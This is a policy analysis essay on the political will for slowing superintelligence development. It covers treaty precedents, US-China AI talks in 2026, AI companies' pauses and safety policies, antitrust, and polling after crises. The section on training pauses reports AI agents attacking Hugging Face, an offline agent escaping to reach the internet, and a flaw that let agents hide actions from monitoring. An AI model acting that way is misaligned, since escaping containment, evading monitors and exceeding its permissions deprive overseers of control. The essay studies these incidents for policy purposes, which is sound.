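Successful agreements are weaker precedents for a global halt to superintelligence development than they look. Armies had come to see chemical weapons as unreliable, and manufacturers could replace CFCs, but no substitute offers what AI companies hope to get from superintelligence. A halt would also require more of the leading powers than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did, since the treaty let them keep their nuclear weapons. The closest match seems to be the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, unless leaders become convinced that nobody could control superintelligence.

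A verified slowdown has better precedents. Washington and Moscow put inspectors in each other's missile bases, and both the INF Treaty and New START lasted longer than the ten years required in *AI 2040*. An AI deal might still not last that long. Of the seven agreements that took effect, only the Iran deal lost a major party within five years. But it was one of only three that gave inspectors access to an adversary's nuclear forces or facilities, and a failure rate of one in three is close to Lifland's estimate of a 35 to 40% chance that an AI deal fails that soon. The sample is far too small to confirm the estimate, but it doesn't suggest that the estimate is too pessimistic.

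Speed is a bigger problem for both. The median wait from proposal to entry into force was seven years, so a treaty proposed in 2027 would take effect in 2034 at that rate. AI Futures Project thinks companies could build smarter-than-human AI well before then.

A chip-tracking accord would require much less political will. Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only countries with certified safety rules could import the most advanced chips. Tracking would begin with a serial number and a register entry for each chip, followed by random audits and later by controls built into the hardware. Access to the chips would give countries a reason to join. Supplier governments could also start without a treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven suppliers of nuclear technology began meeting to agree on export rules and published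 them within four years.

Tracking alone doesn't limit how anyone uses a registered chip, so it would be a poor substitute for a slowdown. It would still be useful preparation for one, much as the earlier treaties prepared the way for New START.

### How AI differs from weapons and CFCs

AI companies have far more to lose than DuPont did. A cap on capability would limit the main business of a company that sells little except AI, whereas DuPont stood to lose only a side business. Investors have also staked enormous sums on continued progress. The missile treaties covered weapons that governments owned and paid for, but an AI treaty would restrict private products with many legitimate users, so the companies would lobby against it from the start. DuPont's reversal suggests, however, that a company already facing strict rules at home may prefer rules that also bind its foreign competitors.

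Thresholds are also harder to define for AI. Inspectors could count missiles, and they can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Unlike the enrichment level needed for a bomb, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year, so a fixed compute limit would gradually stop protecting anyone. Biological weapons are the closest parallel, because a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections.

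The concentrated supply chain for AI chips is an advantage. Belfield points out that many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, compared with between 6 and 59 makers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. A few governments could therefore enforce a chip accord, whereas hundreds of suppliers would undermine one. Belfield concedes that better algorithms could erode this advantage. China's drive to make its own chips also weakens it, because a threat to withhold chips works only on countries that can't make them.

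Restraint could also be easier with AI than with nuclear weapons because an uncontrolled superintelligence, unlike a bomb in storage, could harm the country that built it as much as any other. This is why the cost C falls on both players in the moratorium game. But the shared danger makes restraint easier only if leaders believe in it, and a president who sees AI mainly as a weapon will negotiate as Truman and Stalin did.

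### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments began to discuss AI more seriously in 2026, but they have agreed on very little in writing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, after President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

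President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, and the two governments then published texts that match almost word for word. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese text has "AI", so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about superintelligence as safety researchers use the word. The next round was due by November.

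Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would call for using the U.S.-China AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

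The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a published text, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

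| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | Published text | Matching published text |
| Channel for AI incidents, September | Published text | Matching published text |
| Humans in military AI decisions, November | Bessent, in an interview | Xi's general call for human control of AI |

The difference matters because the two governments have described the same meeting differently before. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that after the May summit, the White House listed agreements on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm. Military AI has a firmer precedent. In 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that affirmation.

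None of these commitments limits AI development. They are very shallow in the sense used by Downs and colleagues, since neither government wants AI to control its missiles anyway, and an incident channel requires little of either. They still go beyond the commitments that existed in April 2026.

### Whether any deal could satisfy both sides

Xi has been more willing than Trump to talk about limits on AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described much the same contrast at the White House in September. But asking for restraint is easy for the country that is behind, because restraint would slow the leading country more.

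Observers on both sides have interpreted the talks according to what they already believed. A centre at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. According to Asia Times, other Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and expected it to tighten controls on Chinese AI anyway. In Washington, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would manage tensions rather than resolve them.

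In the moratorium game, both states always do better if both pause than if both race, because racing equally hard leaves their odds of winning unchanged and only adds danger. A real agreement, however, would change those odds. A freeze would preserve the American lead, which China has no reason to accept for long, while *AI 2040*'s plan would remove most of that lead.

How much of its lead the United States would trade away depends on how much it fears a catastrophe, which the model represents as C. In a winner-takes-all race that the leader has a 73% chance of winning, the model's formula implies that a leader with C = 1 should accept any pause that leaves it at least a 47% chance. An equal footing would then satisfy both sides. At C = 0.5, the leader should insist on at least 55%, so China would have to accept second place. People who say no deal is possible may be assuming that American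 leaders have a low C. Trump's public statements are consistent with that, though a negotiator with a high C would hide it.

China's record on nuclear weapons suggests that it would insist on equality. It has repeatedly declined to join American and Russian limits, saying that its arsenal is much smaller. However, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention at the start and admits that treaty's inspectors, so it doesn't reject foreign inspection in principle. The INF Treaty and New START also set equal limits, and the Soviet Union didn't sign any missile agreement with the United States until it had roughly caught up. By that logic, an AI deal becomes easier as the American lead shrinks, so export controls that preserve the lead could make China less willing to negotiate.

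China would also want relief from US export controls on chips, which many in Washington see as America's main advantage. The two governments could trade chips for inspections, as the Iran deal traded sanctions relief for limits on enrichment. But the United States withdrew from that deal in 2018 after a change of president, so Beijing would have good reason to ask whether a new agreement would survive the next American election.

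The incident channel between the United States and China is a more modest test of political will, and it is already available. To make it work, the two governments have to decide what counts as an incident and how soon to report it. American officials would then have to tell Beijing when an AI agent escaped from a company's test, and Chinese officials would have to tell Washington. Neither government has yet promised to do this.

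## The record of AI companies in restraining themselves

The main attraction of a lab-led plan is that a company can slow down without waiting for Congress or the Chinese government to act. But its leaders have to accept a loss that their competitors may not share. Many leaders have said they would accept it, so the useful evidence is what they did when restraint meant losing time, money or computing power.

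### Statements and the employees' letter

By autumn 2026, the heads of the leading companies were openly asking for limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September he told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies, as Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays.

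The same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a "Part Two", published on 30 November, which proposes principles for legislation and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily. Amodei wants a "speed limit", mainly because he thinks recursive self-improvement may be near, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

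Employees had made a more limited request on 28 July in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

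IFP, a Washington think tank, says the letter makes three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to pace is a good response. It sees empirical support for the first claim and says the other two rest more on qualitative arguments. It also calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, so the signatories may not agree on a remedy.

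Counts of the letter's signatories differ mostly because people kept signing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day, Nolan reported more than 1,200 a day later, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) quotes a count from the first evening, when 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so support among researchers was probably higher.

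Most of these people risked little by signing the letter. Amodei signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so employees weren't defying their bosses. The letter is decent evidence that leaders and staff see the problem the same way, but weak evidence that they would give anything up to address it.

### Published policies

Publishing a written policy takes more political will than giving a speech because outsiders can quote the policy later. About a dozen companies have published frontier AI safety policies. One feature these policies share, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

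Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has set two thresholds. The company won't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Models with "Critical" capability also need safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release them. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can reject them.

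In the same revision, OpenAI loosened the policy by saying it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised not to do so lightly (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). If every company adopted such a clause, one company releasing a high-risk system without those safeguards could lead all the others to lower their standards.

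Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its models outgrew its safeguards. Time magazine reported that a new version in February 2026 dropped this as a unilateral commitment. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A lab-led plan assumes roughly those conditions, but a company that thought it was level with its rivals would have no duty to delay.

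These policies sometimes affect conduct. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it kept many Astra experiments on hold until they met stricter security rules. An earlier break-in by its agents had already forced much of the security work, so it is hard to say how much the policy contributed.

### Delayed and restricted releases

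Companies have held back finished models for longer than they have ever paused training. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse, and released it nine months later. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but gave up a chance to be first by keeping it private, partly to avoid setting off a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

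Restricted releases are now common. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer some models to selected partners before anyone else, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This gives defenders time to fix software flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. The company loses some sales, but its researchers can keep using the model to build the next one, so restricting release gives little extra time to prevent a misaligned takeover.

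Some of the restrictions AI companies place on their products have nothing to do with safety. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September 2026 because it was short of compute.

### Pauses in training

Of the forms of restraint on this list, stopping training requires the greatest sacrifice. No leading company had announced that it was doing so for safety until 2026, when three such announcements came within about four months. Two concerned *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. The third concerned *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.

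| Company | What stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra was dangerous | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September to October | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | Up to 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | None: a decision to raise its own standards | At least six weeks |

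OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause on 18 August, after it had ended. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company ran smaller experiments to check its safeguards. OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly and monitored far more of its research. Under the new procedure, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), an alert goes out within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and staff must stop the run if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30.

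The new controls failed a month later. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline found a way to send questions to a public chatbot (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and then everything else in the table's second row. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own systems to look for other gaps (Prokerala, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026).

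OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access. During the pause, it had set teams of AI agents to break out of their own test environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The article also describes an earlier pilot review in which METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked this.

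OpenAI has since made some of this permanent. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November its staff could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, and a model needed one review before moving from research to use by staff and another before release.

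In August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and said that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had usually been more cautious than OpenAI. Three months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, to allow time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

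Anthropic's delay is better evidence of will than OpenAI's pauses, even though Anthropic stopped less. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI risked lawsuits and further break-ins if it carried on, so pausing was partly self-protection. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. But outsiders can't check what the original schedule was or whether the model would have been ready for training in November.

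### Compute and staff for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new "Superalignment" team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune in 2024 that the team never received that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike said publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

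The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, later put the company's computing capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, about 2% of what OpenAI had two years later, so a commitment meant to last has to be a share of current compute.

In 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors. If that activity took up a quarter of the company's compute, the monitoring would add 5% to its total use. This is real spending that continues for as long as the monitoring runs, but it goes towards catching misbehaviour, whereas the 20% pledged in 2023 was for research into preventing it.

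The best recent figure on safety staffing is for transfers, not total staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety work. That is about 2% of the 5,567 employees listed on LinkedIn in July, though a larger share of its researchers. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) thought such transfers made Anthropic's announcement more than a delay. The transfers may matter more than the six-week pause, since a company loses its researchers' work on capabilities for as long as they stay on safety.

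### Wanting a rule without stopping alone

Altman runs one of the leading AI companies and asks someone else to slow it down. His critics find this absurd, but he may be sincere.

Suppose two equal companies compete for a market worth 100. If both race or both slow down, each expects to get 50. If only one slows down, it gets 20 and the other gets 80. The chance of a catastrophe is 30% if both race, 20% if one does and 10% if neither does, and each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. A company's expected results are then:

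| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50 − 10 = 40 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Race | 80 − 20 = 60 | 50 − 30 = 20 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 20. A rule that made both slow down would give each of them 40. A fine of more than 20 for racing would be enough, because each company would then do better by slowing down, whatever the other did.

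The size of the loss, D, measures how much a company would have to care before it slowed down alone. A company that slows down alone cuts the risk by 10 percentage points but loses 30, so this is worthwhile only if 0.1 × D is greater than 30, or D is above 300. If a rule binds both companies, neither loses market share, so the rule is worthwhile for any D above zero. A company whose D is between 0 and 300 will sincerely ask for a law but refuse to slow down first. With more competitors, one company's restraint removes less of the risk, so the threshold for slowing down alone rises.

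A company with no concern about AI risk can also ask for rules, especially if it expects Congress to do nothing. Support for a specific rule that would bind the company is therefore more informative than support for rules in general. The bill Anthropic circulated was weaker than the one senators were already discussing, and OpenAI's proposal of 30 November stops short of a specific rule. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says developers would have to show their safeguards work before passing agreed thresholds, but OpenAI left open both the threshold and how to pass the check. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has started to publish a measure of how well its models predict text, which could help define a threshold.

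### Antitrust law

American competition law makes it legally risky for AI companies to agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to limit what they produce is a standard example. A safety motive may not protect such an agreement, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

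On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

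Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to share security findings or agree on how to test models. It seems less adequate for an agreement to stop training, because even if regulators say they won't sue, customers still could, and a customer who wins can collect three times the damages. Only Congress could remove that risk entirely. The experts' worry about exemptions is reasonable too, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop products could also use the talks to keep prices up or newcomers out.

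Antitrust law is much more lenient towards joint lobbying than towards agreements between companies. Companies may generally lobby together for a rule even if it would reduce competition. The law therefore encourages what they have done so far, which is to pause separately and ask jointly for legislation. It can't be the reason the separate pauses were short, because no company needs a waiver to stop its own training.

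### Staying at the frontier as a safety strategy

The companies also have a principled reason not to stop. Amodei argues that AI's danger depends on how developers build it, and that this matters even more when many developers can build it. A careful company at the frontier can study the most capable models and show others good practice. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, adds that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

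Any AI company can justify building AI by saying that its rivals would be less careful. In a 2015 email later disclosed in court, Sam Altman suggested that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be better if Google didn't do it first. He and others founded OpenAI that year. In 2021, people who thought OpenAI wasn't careful enough left to found Anthropic. Each new company may have been safer than the one before, but each also gave the others one more competitor to stay ahead of.

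A careful AI company lowers the overall risk only if it doesn't speed up the race too much. Suppose a careless winner would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time and a careful one 20%. If the careful company has a 40% chance of winning, its presence cuts the risk by 0.4 × 10, or four percentage points. If it also shortens the race enough to add five points, the risk is one point higher than it would have been without the company. Nobody knows the real values, and people who work at a company have a motive to assume that it has little effect on the speed of the race.

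The historical evidence is mixed on whether one AI company's restraint influences others. Other companies did follow Anthropic in publishing safety policies, but publishing a policy is easier than pausing. OpenAI's August pause didn't persuade Anthropic to stop, and when Anthropic delayed its own training in November, it gave its own reasons.

### How long a company would slow down

The longest announced stop in training is Anthropic's, at least six weeks. A lab-led plan assumes a lead of two to nine months, so six weeks is about 70% of the shortest lead and 15% of the longest. These percentages overstate how much lead Anthropic gave up, because it delayed one stage of one model while other work continued. A company that works at half speed for six weeks gives up only three weeks of its lead.

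The pauses also ended for a different reason than a pause under a lab-led plan would. OpenAI could restart once it had closed specific security gaps. Under a lab-led plan, the company would have to wait for evidence that a system more capable than its own staff could be trusted, and there is no agreed test for that. Executives would have to keep explaining the delay to investors. Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, which will add to the pressure from investors.

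On the other hand, a company that plans to use its lead for safety has good reason not to use it yet. AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in the development of superintelligence, when the risk is greater and AI systems can do more of the safety research. A company that pauses only briefly in 2026 could therefore be keeping its lead for later rather than showing weak commitment. But the reward for winning will also be larger by then, and the companies haven't said how much of their lead they would use for safety.

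The record suggests that companies would voluntarily slow down for one or two months, and perhaps somewhat longer after a frightening incident. A nine-month slowdown would be about six times as long as the longest delay so far, and few companies would have a large enough lead for it. Amodei writes that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with such a lead would let a competitor pass it if it slowed down for more than a few months, and no leading company has yet knowingly done that by stopping its training.

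## How crises and campaigns change political will

A verified slowdown needs more political will than governments or companies have shown so far, and many of its supporters expect a frightening event to supply the rest. Such events sometimes change the law within weeks, but they can also lead only to hearings and a few failed bills before the public stops worrying.

### Policy windows and focusing events

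The standard account of sudden policy change comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government. Kingdon describes three streams that mostly run separately. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists draft and debate proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups.

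A *policy window* is a short period when the three streams meet and someone can attach an existing proposal to a widely discussed problem. It closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when they try and fail, when key people leave, or when nobody has a workable proposal. Some windows are predictable, such as the one that opens in January 2027, when a new Congress convenes.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied unpredictable crises called *focusing events*. These are sudden, rare and harmful, and officials learn of them at about the same time as the public. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that damage alone did not determine how Congress responded. Scientists and engineers lobbied for earthquake research and safer buildings between disasters, so they had proposals ready after each one. Few people lobbied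 for similar measures against hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief money after them.

AI now has plenty of people with draft laws ready. It also has rich opponents, which earthquake safety never did.

### Six crises and the laws that followed

| Event | Was a proposal ready? | What changed in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Yes, a drug bill from 1961 | Makers had to prove that new drugs work |
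| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Partly | Nuclear plants needed emergency plans, but Congress imposed no moratorium |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | Yes, after more than a decade of debate | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | Partly | No major drilling-safety act |
| Equifax data breach, 2017 | Yes, several bills | Free credit freezes, but no general data-security act |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Partly | A $2.2 trillion relief act, mostly temporary |

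Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the drug regulator, refused to approve it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mostly over prices. A Senate committee had already weakened his bill when a newspaper published Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962. President Kennedy signed a stronger version 87 days later.

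So a near miss can be enough to get a law passed. But the law reflected the bill that happened to be pending more than it reflected the disaster. Thalidomide was an effective but unsafe sedative, yet the main new requirement was proof that drugs are effective.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, released little radiation. Regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year while they rewrote their rules, but the House rejected even a short moratorium on construction permits. American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades afterwards, but orders had already collapsed before the accident because of rising costs and weak demand for electricity.

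Congress responded differently to the two oil spills. It had argued about liability for spills for more than ten years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and it passed a law 17 months later. The Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers and released far more oil. The House passed a safety bill within about three months, but the Senate never voted on it, and Republicans won the House that November. The executive branch tightened the drilling rules itself.

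The Equifax data breach is a closer match to the AI incidents of 2026. Thieves took the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit-reporting company. Congress held hearings and passed one small consumer measure.

Six hand-picked cases can't give a success rate. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) comes closer because it starts from the shootings rather than the laws. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in that state introduced about 15% more gun bills. The study found no significant effect on the laws passed where Democrats controlled the legislature, but Republican legislatures passed more laws *loosening* gun restrictions. A crisis can therefore help the people in power do what they already wanted. After an AI-assisted attack from abroad, a president who sees AI as a race could easily decide to speed up AI development.

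Covid-19 shows that political will can rise quickly in a crisis and then fall a long way. The Senate passed the relief act 96 to 0, and it became law 16 days after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. The act's extra $600 a week for unemployed people ended in July 2020. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws weakening public health powers. The United States may have ended up with less will to use those powers than it had before the crisis, and an AI pause passed in a panic could provoke a similar backlash.

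### Public opinion before and after the 2026 incidents

Two events in 2026 look like focusing events: the government's restriction of Anthropic's flaw-finding Mythos model on 12 June, and the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the attack.

The best before-and-after comparison comes from a poll question on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In trend figures from Quinnipiac University (2026), 44% of respondents said "more harm" in April 2025 and 55% did in March 2026. In September, after both events, 53% said so in the Quinnipiac University Poll.

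The March survey covered 1,397 adults with a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026). Combined with September's margin, this gives a margin of about 4.8 points for the change between the two surveys. The true change was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three, so a large jump in fear is very unlikely, at least on this question. The 11-point rise came before either event.

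Concern about jobs may explain part of that earlier rise. The share of adults expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same 11 months. Most of this increase probably came early, since YouGov (2026) found no significant change on a similar question between September 2025 and February 2026.

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned or excited about AI in daily life. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest survey ran from 22 to 28 June, less than two weeks after the government restricted Mythos, and again found 52%. ChatGPT, which anyone could try, seems to have changed more minds than Mythos, a dangerous model that few people could use.

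Worry can also fade without any disaster being averted. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Answers to questions about catastrophe show a different pattern. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry that AI would end humanity (45% to 42%). By September 2026, 61% of liberals were worried, while conservatives had barely moved, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

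| Question | Earlier | First half of 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March) | 53% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 50% (2025) | 52% (June) | – |
| Liberals worried about the end of humanity (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | – | 61% |
| Conservatives worried about the end of humanity (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | – | 44% |

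These results are consistent if people separate everyday harm from catastrophe. A hack of a technology company by AI agents has little to do with anyone's daily life, but it is an obvious reason to worry about losing control. The July break-in may not be the cause, though, since an earlier YouGov analysis found that fear of human extinction was already rising during 2025.

Headlines from September also suggest that concern about AI was rising. They include Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But by then company leaders were warning about AI in public, and YouGov notes that its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of such warnings. People may have been reacting to these warnings more than to the agents.

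To tell a brief reaction from a lasting change in opinion, a pollster would have to ask the same questions just before an event, just after it and again some months later. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) follows part of this design, with matching surveys in February–March and June–July. A third round would be more useful than another one-off poll.

The growing gap between liberals' and conservatives' concern about AI could matter more than the average level of concern. In the September YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Voters in both parties still support safety standards. But if AI becomes as partisan an issue as guns, the next incident might raise political will in one party and lower it in the other.

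### Whether officials moved more than the public

In December 2025, the Trump administration was threatening states that regulated AI, but six months later it was restricting an American company's model. In the months after the July break-in, senators drafted a power to block unsafe models, Sanders and Casar proposed their ban, and the US and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. More than 1,000 AI company employees asked for the means to slow down, and OpenAI paused some of its training.

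Officials and company leaders therefore seem to have moved more than the public did. However, much of this movement consisted of hearings and draft bills, which commit nobody to anything, as the aftermath of the Equifax breach showed. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. Some of the movement also had causes that predate the break-in, since Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft in June. The Mythos restriction and the training pause are better evidence because both required a real sacrifice, but neither needed a vote in Congress.

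Public opinion also had less need to change. In March, 74% of adults already thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Fox News reports that most voters have doubted since 2023 that Washington could regulate it properly. These voters lacked a reason to put AI ahead of other issues, and none of the repeated questions measures that.

After the July incident, Kokotajlo raised the odds of a verified slowdown from 15% to 18% and cut the odds of a race from 30% to 20%, according to the host of an August Lawfare interview. Three of the ten points taken from the race therefore went to a slowdown, and the other seven presumably went to outcomes in between. If all seven went to a lab-led plan, Kokotajlo's safety estimates imply that the overall chance of avoiding takeover rose by a little over three points. That is a large change for one incident that apparently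 killed nobody, but it is one person's judgment, made within weeks of it. The encouraging sign Kokotajlo mentioned was the employees' petition and the companies' response to it, not polls.

### What messages can do, and for how long

Campaigners can try to persuade people without waiting for a crisis. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the common complaint that such campaigns distract people from present harms. But people who worry more don't necessarily support a treaty, and a headline's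 effect a minute later is weak evidence of how people would vote in an election.

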